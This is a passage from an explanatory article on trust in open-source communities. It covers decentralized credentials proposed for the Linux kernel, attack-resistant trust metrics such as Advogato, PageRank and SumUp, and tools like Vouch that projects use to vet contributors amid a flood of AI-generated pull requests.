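| Membership credential | A community, such as the kernel project | The community has accepted the holder as a member |
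| Personhood credential | A community that gives each person only one | The holder is a real person and has not received a second one from the same issuer |

A decentralized identifier is a permanent label that leads to a document listing the holder's current keys. If Ana replaces her key, she updates the document and keeps the identifier. Relationship credentials refer to the identifier, so she would not have to collect them again the way Debian's developers did when they replaced their short keys. The credentials can also expire, and their issuers can revoke them.

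Proof of personhood means showing that an online participant is a real person, not a bot or a duplicate account. Some projects do this with biometrics. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, uses a device called the Orb. LF Decentralized Trust considers a biometric database a serious threat to privacy and relies on communities to issue personhood credentials. A community's credentials are therefore only as reliable as its method of detecting people who join twice.

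The scheme hides the social graph, the record of who knows whom, by giving each relationship its own identifiers. Ana uses one identifier with Ben and another with Carla. Each pair exchanges credentials over a private channel, so an outsider can't map Ana's contacts. When she needs to prove she is a person, her software can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

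But hiding the graph also makes it harder to study. Wolf and Quiroga needed Debian's public signatures to see that part of its web had gone stale. Hiding the graph also makes it harder for outsiders to look for a suspicious group of developers vouching for one another.

### Has the kernel adopted it?

In a December 2025 discussion started by a developer known as Foxboron, Ryabitsev wrote that he hoped to have a replacement within a couple of months, and a way to stop depending on OpenPGP by mid-2026. He also warned that an established web of trust is hard to replace because, as with Facebook, people stay where everyone else is. In February 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took part in a session on how the new credentials were being implemented to replace the kernel's web, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026). In *The Linux Kernel Trusts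 Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, Affinidi, a company developing the software, more cautiously described Linux ID as still being explored.

That month the developers also released OpenVTC, which is meant to let open-source projects set up their own systems for issuing membership credentials. They had just tried the technology at a one-day event with 200 attendees. Affinidi counted 251 connections between attendees and 148 relationship credentials, while LF Decentralized Trust reported more than 650 connections between people. The trial showed that newcomers could use the app there, but it did not test whether the system could resist an attacker.

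As the next step, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) planned in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* to hold a demonstration in Prague on 7 October 2026 to show that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt. LF Decentralized Trust wanted a version for the kernel ready for maintainers to review at a second meeting there the next day.

The kernel does not appear to have adopted it. Kernel.org's instructions for joining still require PGP signatures and do not mention the new credentials. The change log of *ukleinek's fork of pgpkeys.git*, Kleine-König's copy of the keyring, shows the administrators still adding new developers' keys in 2026 and writing a program to warn people before their keys expire.

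Some developers doubt that the kernel needs such an elaborate system. When Thorsten Leemhuis posted the announcement, someone asked in reply whether this was just the 30-year-old PGP web of trust again. In Foxboron's discussion, another developer thought a signed list of maintainers and their keys would be enough for Arch Linux. Such a list would be much simpler, and people could change keys without collecting signatures, but everyone would have to trust whoever signed it.

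### A real person may still be an attacker

The best argument for the scheme is that it makes deception harder. Contributors would prove their identity to an issuer such as an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation, and then collect vouches from maintainers over time. Affinidi argues that an attacker would find it much harder to corrupt someone with a long history across several independent issuers than to build a modest reputation from nothing. Its chief executive, Glenn Gore, concedes that the scheme only makes an attack more difficult.

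How much harder vouching makes an attack depends on what a project requires. An attacker needs only one cooperative employer if the project accepts a single employer's vouch. Requiring vouches from several issuers over several years will keep out more attackers, but it will also turn away many honest newcomers.

Proof of personhood is the weakest defense against infiltrators. LF Decentralized Trust calls proving that a developer is "a real and trusted person" a specific case of proof of personhood, but a personhood credential by definition reveals only that the holder is a person. It can stop someone from posing as twenty contributors, but an intelligence officer is a real person and could obtain a credential honestly. Reed and colleagues also mention North Korean developers who get work at companies and open-source projects. They are real people too, so an issuer would have to check their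 names or nationality to catch them.

Verified names might deter some attackers. After the XZ backdoor was discovered, an LWN reader, epa (2024), in *Verify the identity of developers*, imagined reserving key roles for people with a clear track record who lived where Western courts could prosecute them. The reader thought planting a developer would then be much harder than inventing an identity, but expected some moles to remain and called this a dystopian future that probably nobody wanted. Such a rule would also exclude honest contributors because of where they live.

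None of these credentials measures competence either. A relationship credential, such as a PGP signature, records only that two people know each other. A maintainer can judge competence only by reading someone's code and working with them.

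## How can trust be computed from who vouches for whom?

In Debian and the Linux kernel, a few administrators decide whom to admit. A community with many thousands of members would need software to do some of this work. It would start from a trust graph like the one researchers drew of PGP keys, with an arrow for each vouch. A trust metric is a rule for computing from this graph whom to accept, or how far to trust each party. Most metrics also need a seed, the parties assumed to be trustworthy at the start.

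GnuPG's rule about full and marginal signatures is a trust metric with the user's key as its seed. But GnuPG also requires users to rate every introducer by hand, which few people did, so researchers have looked for metrics that need only the graph and a seed.

### Counting endorsements

The easiest metric to compute has no seed and just counts endorsements. GitHub does this with stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and many developers treat a high count as a sign of quality. But stars can be bought, and in 2023 the developers of Dagster, an open-source data tool, found a seller offering 1,000 for $64. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, searched records of GitHub activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave stars in suspicious patterns. They found that the trade had surged in 2024 and that most of the suspected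 fake stars promoted short-lived projects containing malware disguised as things like pirated software and game cheats.

Other sites have had the same trouble. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, mentions a poll on the best computer science school in which students wrote scripts to vote repeatedly for their own schools, and companies that sold votes from large numbers of fake YouTube accounts. These are all Sybil attacks. An attacker needs little more than a new account to add an endorsement, so a bare count mostly measures how many accounts someone was willing to create or buy.

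### Following chains from a seed

A seed makes fake accounts less useful, because they are ignored until someone connected to the seed vouches for one of them. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) describes the simplest such metric, which accepts everyone connected to the seed by a chain of vouches. Suppose Ana is the seed, she vouches for Ben, and Ben vouches for Carla. If an attacker deceives Carla into vouching for one fake account, that account can vouch for a thousand more, and the metric accepts them all. Larger networks are at greater risk, because the attacker needs to deceive only one member.

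Limiting the length of the chain helps little. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, points out that an attacker can get around the limit by deceiving someone at least two steps inside it. If the limit is five steps and the deceived member is three steps from the seed, the attacker's first account is at four steps and every account it vouches for is at five. A metric that scores people by their shortest chain to the seed has the same weakness, because the attacker's accounts score almost as well as the deceived member, however many there are.

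A better metric would require several chains of vouching that don't all depend on the same person. An attacker would then have to deceive several people, though we still have to work out how many.

### How many keys must an attacker steal?

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, worked out how well any metric of this kind could possibly resist attack. They studied networks like PGP's, in which the attacker wants users to accept a forged key, one that carries someone else's name. They assumed that every key has the same number of certifiers, *d*, and that users want to accept nearly all genuine keys. Without the second assumption, a metric could be perfectly secure by rejecting every key.

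An attacker can exploit a trust network in at least two ways. In a node attack, the attacker steals a private key and can sign anything as its owner. In an edge attack, the owner keeps the key but the attacker deceives them into vouching for an untrustworthy signer. Edge attacks are usually easier, since an email forged to look like it came from a friend may be enough.

Suppose ten people have certified Erik's key and most users accept it. An attacker steals those ten people's keys, uses them to certify a fake key in Erik's name, and stops users from receiving the ten certificates on his real key. The fake key now has the same position in the graph that the real one had. A metric that depends only on the shape of the graph cannot distinguish them, so everyone who accepted the real key will accept the fake. The same argument works for any number *d* of certifying keys, so no such metric can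 withstand the theft of all *d* keys that certify a widely accepted key.

Deceiving people takes more work than stealing keys, because in this model a deceived signer vouches for another signer and never directly for the forgery. The attacker therefore creates ten new keys to stand in for Erik's ten certifiers, and has to deceive the people who vouched for the real ones. If ten people vouched for each certifier, that means deceiving 100 people, or fewer if some of them vouched for more than one certifier. Levien and Aiken write the number as α*d*², where α is 1 with no overlap and smaller with some. They hoped that α would be above 0.5 in real networks. With *d* = 10 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs either 10 stolen keys or 50 deceived signers.

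These figures are upper limits on what a metric could achieve, and Levien and Aiken found a metric that nearly reaches them. It uses maximum flow, a standard calculation of how much of something, such as water, can get from one point of a network to another when each point can carry only a limited amount. In this metric, trust flows from the user through the graph to the key in question, and the user accepts the key if one full unit arrives. Most keys along the way can carry only 1/*d* of a unit. All the trust that reaches a forgery has to pass through keys the attacker has stolen, so with *d* = 10, nine stolen keys deliver at most nine-tenths of a unit and the user rejects the forgery.

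Users close to the stolen keys are an exception. A user may have vouched for only two or three people, so the metric lets keys near the user carry more than 1/*d*. Otherwise too little trust would flow from the user for them to accept anyone. A thief therefore needs fewer keys to fool a user if those keys are nearby, but only a few users are affected. In a network of 10,000 keys with ten certifiers each, Levien and Aiken's formula implies that stealing nine keys could fool at most 90 users, or 0.9%.

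They also compared their metric with earlier ones. The table applies their formulas to a network with *d* = 10 and α = 0.5.

| How the metric scores a key | Stolen keys needed | Deceived signers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest chain | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that some chain survives if links fail at random | 1 | 1, who must vouch for 10 keys |
| Number of short chains with no key in common | 10 | 10 |
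| Maximum flow | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum flow, adjusted to resist deception | 10 | 50 |

Even with the best metric, security depends on how many people have certified each key. Levien and Aiken found that, in the PGP data McBurnett collected in 1996, about 35% of the keys in the largest strongly connected set had only one certifier within that set. A user of that network could either reject a large share of genuine keys or accept forgeries from anyone who stole a single key. To avoid this choice, each owner would have needed perhaps ten certifiers, but many people had trouble finding two.

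### Advogato

An attacker who steals enough keys can forge any number of identities. The metrics above evaluate each key separately, so an attacker who has fooled a user once will be able to do so again with the same keys. Levien proposed evaluating the whole network at once to limit the total number of bad accounts accepted, an approach he called a group trust metric.

He tested it on Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that he launched in November 1999. Members certified each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used the results to decide who could post articles. It also published everyone's level, which could help a project owner decide how far to trust a stranger's code. The seed was a fixed set of accounts written into the software.

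The metric gives each account a capacity that depends on its distance from the seed. According to Ruderman, the seed had a capacity of 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, those three steps away had 50, and capacity kept falling with distance. Trust flows out from the seed along the certifications. Each account uses one unit to be accepted and can pass on the rest, so an account with a capacity of 50 can support at most 49 others.

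To compute this as a maximum flow, the software splits each account A into two halves, A− and A+. Trust enters at A−. An arrow with a capacity of 1 leads from A− to a drain shared by all accounts. Another arrow leads from A− to A+ with a capacity of *c* − 1, where *c* is the account's capacity. If A has certified B, an arrow with no limit leads from A+ to B−. The software finds the largest flow from the seed to the drain and accepts every account whose arrow to the drain carries a unit. It fills the shortest routes first, so an account never passes trust on without being accepted itself.

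Attackers can create any number of accounts and have them certify each other, but trust can reach those accounts only through members who have certified at least one of them. Levien called such members confused. A confused member *x* with capacity *c*ₓ can pass on at most *c*ₓ − 1 units, so the number of bad accounts that the metric accepts is at most

Σ (*c*ₓ − 1), added up over all confused members.

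If an attacker deceives three members with capacities of 50, 8 and 2, the metric accepts at most 49 + 7 + 1 = 57 bad accounts, no matter how many the attacker creates.

The drawback is that a new certification elsewhere in the graph can cause the metric to drop an honest member it used to accept, because accounts compete for a limited supply of trust. With the simpler metrics, an extra vouch never causes a member to be dropped.

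Levien reported that Advogato had built a graph of more than 1,000 active accounts and had very little spam or trolling, which he called strong anecdotal evidence for the metric. Advogato shows that people will certify each other by hand if they get something in return, but a small site for programmers may not have attracted many determined attackers.

### Ruderman's attack

The bound on bad accounts is useful only if members with high capacities are harder to deceive. Ruderman doubted that they were, since there is little reason to think that someone four steps from the seed is four times as hard to trick as someone five steps away. More seriously, he found that the bound uses capacities as they stand after the attack, and the attacker can raise them. This problem remains even if the difficulty of deceiving a member is exactly proportional to that member's capacity.

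In his example, capacities fall with distance from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. The attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and another 400 members on the outskirts with a capacity of 1 each, for a total capacity of 800. Those on the outskirts can't pass on any trust, so the original capacities would allow at most 399 bad accounts. But the attacker gets the high-capacity member to certify a fake account, and has that account certify the 400 others. This puts them two steps beyond the high-capacity member and raises their capacities from 1 to 25. The bound on bad accounts becomes 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

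Ruderman writes that the metric would accept "up to" 9,999 bad accounts. A higher capacity lets a member pass on more trust but doesn't give them more trust to pass on, so the attacker would reach that number only if enough trust flowed from the seed to all 400 members. The example still shows that the guarantee can become more than ten times weaker during an attack, without any extra effort from the attacker.

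In the version of the attack in Ruderman's blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, the important member certifies the other deceived members directly. Matt Brubeck objected in the comments that an attacker can influence what people think of the attacker's own accounts, but not what they think of other honest members. If deceived members certify only bad accounts, Levien's proof holds. Ruderman replied that the attacker could put a fake account between the important member and the others, as in the example above, and that this would make the attack at most four times as hard. Brubeck agreed.

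A cruder problem had already appeared on the site itself when someone registered the name "rms", the usual nickname of Richard Stallman, who leads the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified this fake account as a Master, the fourth-highest number on the site, so the metric rated it a Master. One member had certified it even though he was fairly sure it wasn't Stallman, because he felt that Stallman deserved the recognition.

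The stranger using Stallman's name did not need to attack the algorithm, because members certified the account without checking who owned it. They were supposed to be certifying a trustworthy and competent developer. Their judgment of competence may well have been right for Stallman, but it was worthless for the stranger. Ruderman noticed other reasons for careless certifications. Members could see who had certified whom, so they might feel obliged to certify a friend as a Master. The site also used certifications to choose which diaries to show each reader, which encouraged people to certify entertaining writers.

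### Random walks

Ruderman preferred PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. It treats a link as an endorsement. In its model, a surfer starts on some page and follows links at random, stopping at each page with a fixed probability *p*. A page's score is the probability that the surfer stops there. The same calculation works for people who vouch for one another.

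If the surfer is equally likely to start at any page, an attacker can gain rank by creating a huge number of pages. If the surfer always starts from a trusted seed, fake pages get visits only through links from real ones. Ruderman proved that the combined score of all the bad pages is then at most (1/*p* − 1) times the score that the confused pages had before the attack.

To reach a bad page from a trusted one, the surfer must first visit a confused page and then continue, which the surfer does with probability 1 − *p* at each page. The attack doesn't affect the chance of ever reaching a confused page, because the attacker has changed nothing on the way there. That chance is at most 1/*p* times the confused pages' original score, since the surfer stops with probability *p* on arriving. Multiplying this limit by 1 − *p* gives the bound.

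PageRank's inventors suggested *p* = 0.15, which makes the factor about 5.7. If an attacker deceives members who hold 1% of the total score, all the fake accounts together can get at most about 5.7%. Ruderman's trick against Advogato doesn't work here, because the bound uses scores from before the attack. A larger *p* gives more protection, but it shortens the walks and leaves many honest people far from the seed with almost nothing. Tran and colleagues were less impressed with the usual setting, because multiplying a score several times over is still a large gain for an attacker.

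PageRank produces a ranking, while Advogato's metric gives a yes or no, which is more convenient for deciding who may post. Levien observed that both resist attack because a bad account must divide a fixed amount of trust among the accounts it vouches for. He conjectured, without proof, that every attack-resistant metric has this property.

EigenTrust applies a similar calculation to file-sharing networks. Users rate each other after every exchange, so the ratings are records of behaviour, whereas Advogato used opinions. The system combines the ratings into one score per user, giving more weight to ratings from users with high scores. It still needs a seed of users trusted in advance, so Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, do not count it as fully decentralised. Tran and colleagues add that a patient attacker can still earn a good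 score and then exploit it.

### Why there has to be a seed

A theoretical result explains why all these systems need to trust someone at the start. In 2002 John Douceur showed that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises this result as holding except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

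*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the shape of the graph and gives nobody special treatment. PageRank, for example, is symmetric if the surfer is equally likely to start anywhere. For any symmetric function, there is a graph in which creating fake accounts helps an attacker.

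The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose an attacker creates one fake account for each honest member and has the fakes vouch for one another in exactly the same pattern as the honest members. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give each fake the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an account that ranks level with the most respected person in the community, without having deceived anyone. Copying a large network takes some effort, but lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, give a stronger version of the theorem, in which the function fails even if the attacker can add only one account.

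A seed breaks the symmetry because only one half contains it. The attacker then needs someone in the honest half to vouch for a fake. Levien thought it was wrong to conclude from the failure of weak metrics that the world needs a central identity service. His metric doesn't contradict Douceur's result, since it lets some fake accounts in and only limits their number. But someone still has to choose the seed. On Advogato, the person who ran the site chose it, which gave him much of the power of a central authority.

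### Scores that depend on who is asking

Users can avoid relying on someone else's seed by making themselves the seed, as in PGP. Different users then see different scores for the same person. The guarantees these personal metrics can provide depend on what the attacker wants.

An attacker can't raise an account's score by creating fake accounts if the score is the maximum flow from the user to that account, because the fakes add no new routes from honest people. Authors disagree on whether the attacker can still overtake someone else in the ranking. According to Loiseau's slides the attacker can, but Stannat and colleagues say that maximum flow prevents it. Loiseau lists PathRank, which ranks people by their shortest path from the user, as secure against both attacks.

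If accounts are ranked by their shortest path from the user, a fake account behind the attacker is always further away than the attacker's main account, so it can never improve on the attacker's own rank. But it can still rank well enough for the user to accept it, and so can a thousand others, which is why shortest paths did so badly in Levien and Aiken's comparison.

For open-source software, the number of accepted accounts usually matters more, since each could submit code or publish a package. Computing maximum flow separately for each account works badly here, because an attacker with one well-regarded account can have it vouch for any number of fakes, each of which may get the same score as the original. Stannat and colleagues call this a parallel attack. In a serial attack, the fakes form a chain in which each vouches for the next.

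Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, argued that attacks with fake accounts are unavoidable in systems where people earn a score by doing work for others and spend it by receiving work. Under a few reasonable conditions, they wrote, an attacker can always get work for nothing by claiming that fake accounts have done some. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof ignored the honest work an attacker must do first to be believed, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. After correcting this, Stannat and colleagues showed that some metrics keep the attacker's total gain within a fixed multiple of that honest work, as long as fake accounts have to share trust and chains of them earn less and less.

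In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) turned these conditions into a practical metric. It divides the trust each person passes on among the people they vouch for, reduces trust at each step of a chain, and penalises anyone whose trust arrives almost entirely through one person. They tested it on almost three years of likes, posts and votes by 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation. They simulated an attacker who was already among the ten most reputable participants and added fake accounts every week. Reducing trust along chains limited the attacker's gain. The penalty for relying on one person reduced it further and distorted honest people's scores less.

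They also found that giving less weight to old feedback made the attack more profitable, although many designers would expect the opposite. Recent feedback then counted for more, and the attacker could always supply new accounts with recent feedback.

A score can also be limited by the user's own experience. *Anduin* (2026) proposes this for online marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell services. A buyer trusts a new seller to the extent that other customers of the buyer's known sellers have also paid the new one. The score is the maximum flow through these payments, so it can never exceed what the buyer has paid to sellers it already knows. An attacker can't raise that limit by inventing thousands of customers. However, all sellers who reach the limit get the same score, so the buyer can't tell which is better.

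### How many honest people will vouch for a fake?

All these guarantees limit the damage per mistaken vouch. SumUp, a voting system designed by Tran and colleagues, collects votes as a flow through a social network, starting from a trusted account. Links near that account have enough capacity to carry the expected number of votes, but each link further out can carry only one. An attacker with five links from honest users can therefore cast only about five bogus votes, however many accounts the attacker controls. In tests on data from several social networks, SumUp still counted more than 80% of honest votes, provided there were no more voters than expected.

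Tran and colleagues also applied it to past votes on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. It flagged hundreds of articles that Digg had listed as popular. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers judged that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

SumUp and similar systems assume that attackers have few links from honest people. *Distributed Computing Column 43*, in an introduction to Yu, gives the usual reasoning that someone can easily create many identities but will struggle to get many honest users to befriend them all. This is plausible where a link reflects a real friendship, but it was clearly false on Advogato, where 288 people vouched for a fake account because they recognised the name. A limit of one bad account per mistaken vouch gives little protection if mistaken vouches are that easy to get.

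Some systems instead look for fake accounts by finding groups with few links to everyone else. This requires honest members to be well connected to each other. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attackers can defeat many of these methods by operating at the edge of the network, where honest members also have few links. Most newcomers to open source are at that edge.

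### Distrust and new names

Some tools let people record distrust as well as trust, so that they can warn others about malicious accounts. Vouch, a recent tool for vetting contributors, includes a way to denounce people. Distrust is difficult to use in a trust metric. If the metric counts distrust from everyone, an attacker's fake accounts can denounce honest members, so it should count distrust only from people it already accepts. An attacker can also block a warning from reaching the user, which can make the user accept someone dangerous, whereas blocking a vouch can only make the user accept fewer people.

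The biggest problem with warnings is that their target can come back under another name, which researchers call whitewashing. Tran and colleagues designed SumUp to deal with this by penalising links instead of accounts. When users report a bogus vote, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried it. The attacker can create a new account behind the same link, but less trust will get through. The honest person at the other end of the link also loses influence, which gives people a reason to be careful about whom they vouch for. Google was believed to do something similar by lowering the rank of sites that linked to known spam.

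A simple game in Loiseau's slides shows how much damage cheats can do when they can easily take new names. Players meet in random pairs each round. Two who cooperate get one point each, while someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets two points and the partner loses one. If everyone can see who has cheated before and refuses to cooperate with them, players do better by cooperating as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If players remember only their own encounters, a cheat among 100 players can keep finding new victims, so cooperating is better only for those who value the next round at more than 99% of the present one. Shared records therefore make cooperation much easier to sustain, but this advantage disappears if players can cheat and return under a new name that has no record.

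One solution is to charge for new names. Loiseau mentions an entry fee, and Ruderman notes that PageRank would be harder to attack if its random surfer started only from the main pages of registered domains, which cost about $10 each. A fee also keeps out honest people who can't or won't pay.

If people can easily replace their names, communities have to distrust every newcomer, because any of them might be a returning cheat. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that this distrust is inefficient but unavoidable unless each person can get only one name and never replace it. They described a way to issue such names with standard cryptography while keeping them pseudonymous. Proof of personhood is a more recent attempt to do the same thing. In open source, the distrust falls on first-time contributors, who look the same as a cheat returning under a new name.

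### Does trust pass along a chain?

A trust metric assumes that if Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, Ana has some reason to trust Carla. Many people doubt this. In the LWN comment *Six degrees of separation*, neilbrown (2025) objected that he trusts different people about different things, such as food, music or judging character. He wrote that at most one of these kinds of trust could pass from person to person, and only to a very limited extent.

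The objection is strongest against metrics that use one kind of vouch for everything. On Advogato, certifying someone as a Master meant they were a good developer, but it also gave their certifications more influence, so a brilliant programmer who certified people carelessly could do considerable harm. Levien and Aiken's model avoids this by using separate certificates for who owns a key and for how reliably the owner certifies others, much as PGP separates validity from owner trust. A chain then makes sense if everyone before the last link is good at judging the particular claim in the last link.

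Trust is easiest to compute from vouches for identity, because checking a key fingerprint is simple and most careful people would do it in much the same way. Judging competence takes expertise, and someone who can recognise a good web developer may not know who should be working on encryption. Good intentions are harder still to judge, because someone who hides bad ones can deceive everyone in the chain.

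Reducing trust at each step, as MeritRank does, partly accounts for this, but the reduction depends only on distance. If Ben vouched for Carla's cooking, Ana has learned nothing about Carla's code, even though Carla is only two steps away. Separate graphs for separate questions would solve that, but they would spread the same few vouches more thinly, and Levien and Aiken's results show that security falls quickly when each person has only one or two vouches.

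neilbrown accepted that trust in people matters in software development, but thought that it mostly concerns the social side. Developers should analyse and test code on the assumption that it has bugs, he wrote, no matter who wrote it.

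## How do projects vet contributors now that AI can write the code?

Testing every change on the assumption that it has bugs takes time, which maintainers have always been short of. For decades, the effort of contributing limited how many changes they had to check. A stranger had to understand the code, write a change and explain it before a maintainer saw anything, and people rarely did this unless they cared about the project.

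In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026), Ashley Wolf, who directs the company's open source programs, described how contributing to projects has become easier. Pull requests had already lowered the barriers, which Wolf thinks was good because the old ones kept out people with useful ideas. Generative AI then let anyone produce a pull request in seconds, but reviewing one took as much work as before. Wolf believes most contributors still mean well, but their numbers alone can overwhelm a project.

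Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and needs half an hour to review each pull request. If ten arrive that week, she can review them all. If forty arrive and only eight are good, she will get to about two of the good ones, unless she can tell which are good before reading them. The tools in this section are meant to help her choose which to review.

Security reports have the same problem. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people who found security flaws in it after a surge of AI-generated reports, each of which took hours to check. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* mentions seven reports arriving within 16 hours. Ending the payments removed one reason to send bad reports, but most projects can't do the same because they never paid for contributions.

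### Rules about AI and limits on pull requests

Many projects began by writing rules on AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looked for such rules in 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found them in 118. Of these, 78% allowed contributors to use AI and 22% discouraged it. About half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a human to take part, usually by reviewing and understanding the code before submitting it.

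The rules vary widely. The developers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, allow AI assistance but not autonomous agents. The developers of immich, a photo program, ask people not to submit AI-generated pull requests, because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. The developers of ClickHouse, a database, treat AI as an ordinary tool that nobody needs to disclose. Hora and Robbes also found vague rules, such as those that apply only to "significant" or "meaningful" use of AI.

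A rule like this is hard to enforce. Maintainers can't reliably tell whether someone used AI. They have to ask questions to find out whether a contributor understands the code, and that takes up the time they were trying to save. But the rule does give them a reason to close a bad pull request without a long argument.

GitHub has added controls that don't depend on contributors' honesty. A project can now let only its collaborators open pull requests, or turn pull requests off. It can also temporarily restrict what certain users may do. In the February post, GitHub promised a way to delete spam pull requests. It said it was considering letting projects set conditions, such as requiring every pull request to refer to an existing issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and planned work). It was also considering automated tools that would compare contributions with a project's guidelines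 and suggest which ones to read first.

Limiting pull requests to collaborators solves the problem of volume, but it also removes the usual way for a stranger to become a collaborator. Projects that still want new people need another way to admit them.

### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, built a tool for vetting contributors in early February 2026 for Ghostty, a terminal program he maintains in his free time. *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), the tool's documentation, which Hashimoto published under his username, says that every project already has some people it trusts, so those people should explicitly state which newcomers may take part. Hashimoto leaves each project to decide whom to admit and on what grounds, saying, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

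A project keeps its decisions in a text file called VOUCHED.td. The ending stands for "Trustdown", a pun on the text format Markdown. Each line names one account, and a minus sign marks an account that the project has denounced. A short list might look like this:

```
# People who may open pull requests
github:ana
github:ben
-github:quickfixes Repeatedly submitted untested code
```

Vouch treats every account as vouched, denounced or unknown. When someone opens a pull request, Vouch looks up the author. It lets bots and collaborators with write access through without a vouch. For everyone else, the usual settings block both unknown and denounced accounts, and a project can have Vouch close their pull requests automatically. A more lenient setting blocks only denounced accounts. CRAN's *Package {voucher}*, the manual for an add-on that brings Vouch to projects in the R programming language,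 confirms that both settings block denounced users.

Maintainers can usually update the file without editing it by hand. According to Vouch's *Manage by Discussion*, a maintainer can reply "vouch" to a newcomer's post, and the software adds the newcomer to the list. Replying "denounce" blocks the person, and "unvouch" removes them from the list. The maintainer can add a reason.

At first, only people with write access to a project could vouch. NewReleases' *github mitchellh/vouch v1.2.0* describes a later version that also accepts vouches from people with GitHub's triage role and lets a project name others who may vouch. Being vouched for doesn't by itself give someone the right to vouch for others. An attacker therefore can't use one accepted account to add fake ones, and has to persuade someone with permission to vouch for each account separately.

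Ghostty's contributor guide asks newcomers to open a discussion and briefly describe what they want to change and why, in their own words, not an AI's. A maintainer approves by replying "!vouch", and the newcomer can then send pull requests. Until then, a bot closes any pull requests they open. People who contributed before Ghostty introduced Vouch must follow the same process. The guide allows contributors to write code with AI as long as they can explain what it does without AI's help.

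Hashimoto writes in the tool's FAQ, quoted by It's FOSS, that getting vouched for shouldn't be difficult and that people can usually just introduce themselves. The requirement is meant to stop people from sending careless pull requests to projects they know nothing about. A vouched contributor can submit code, but a maintainer still has to review it before merging.

Vouch restores a little of the effort that used to filter contributors. It saves maintainers time because a one-paragraph introduction is much quicker to read than a few hundred lines of code. But a vouch based on an introduction is little evidence of competence, and it does not show who controls the account. Vouch should work well against people who send the same sort of pull request to many projects and won't stop to introduce themselves, but much less well against anyone willing to have an AI agent write the introductions.

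### Three projects that share lists

Projects can also read each other's lists, so that someone vouched for in one can contribute to another without asking again. NewReleases' *github mitchellh/vouch v1.1.0* describes the setting that makes the pull-request check use a list in a different repository, which lets an organisation keep one list for all its projects. mitchellh hopes that projects with similar values will share their decisions in a larger web of trust.

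These imports do not appear to chain, which limits how far a bad decision can spread. A VOUCHED.td file contains only comments and accounts, so it cannot point to another list. A project that reads its neighbour's file gets the neighbour's own decisions, but not those the neighbour borrowed from others. Mozilla deliberately set the same limit in cargo-vet, a tool for sharing reviews of Rust packages. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that this keeps trust relationships direct and easy to reason about.

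Alder, Birch and Cedar are three imaginary projects. Alder has vouched for 20 people and Birch for 30. Cedar's maintainers approve everyone who asks, so their list has 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to spammers. Nobody is on more than one list. Birch accepts anyone on its own list or Cedar's, and Alder accepts anyone on its own list or Birch's.

Birch now accepts 1,030 accounts, including all 50 spammers that Cedar carelessly let in. Alder accepts only 50 accounts, none of them spammers, because Birch's file does not contain Cedar's names.

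This protection disappears if Birch's maintainers copy Cedar's list into their own file, perhaps to have only one list to maintain. Alder then accepts 1,050 accounts, including all the spammers, even though nobody at Alder has changed anything. Spammers can also get through one at a time. A spammer whom Birch accepts because of Cedar's list might send a few decent pull requests, and a maintainer might then add the account to Birch's own list, which Alder reads.

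Denouncements spread in the same way. If a Cedar maintainer denounces an honest contributor after an argument, that person may also be unable to contribute to Birch. If Birch had already vouched for them, its maintainers would have to decide what to do. Most projects would be safer using other projects' lists as a reason to look more closely at someone, and making the final decision themselves.

### How widely do projects use Vouch?

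Hashimoto created Vouch's GitHub repository on 5 February 2026, and it had 3,024 stars by 16 February. Stars show interest in the tool but don't measure its use.

A better indication comes from *Show HN*, in which the developer rosslazer announced Vouchbook, a program that searches GitHub for VOUCHED.td lists and combines them into a score for each contributor. When a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News suggested a more careful scoring method, rosslazer answered that there was "so little adoption of vouch" that the simplest one would do for now.

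That was in February, when Hashimoto's own posts were more upbeat. He reported that more repositories were adopting Vouch and that the results were positive, but gave no numbers. Development continued to at least version 1.4.2, which suggests that someone was still using it. But stars, a remark on Hacker News and Hashimoto's own impression are poor evidence of how common the tool had become by the end of the year.

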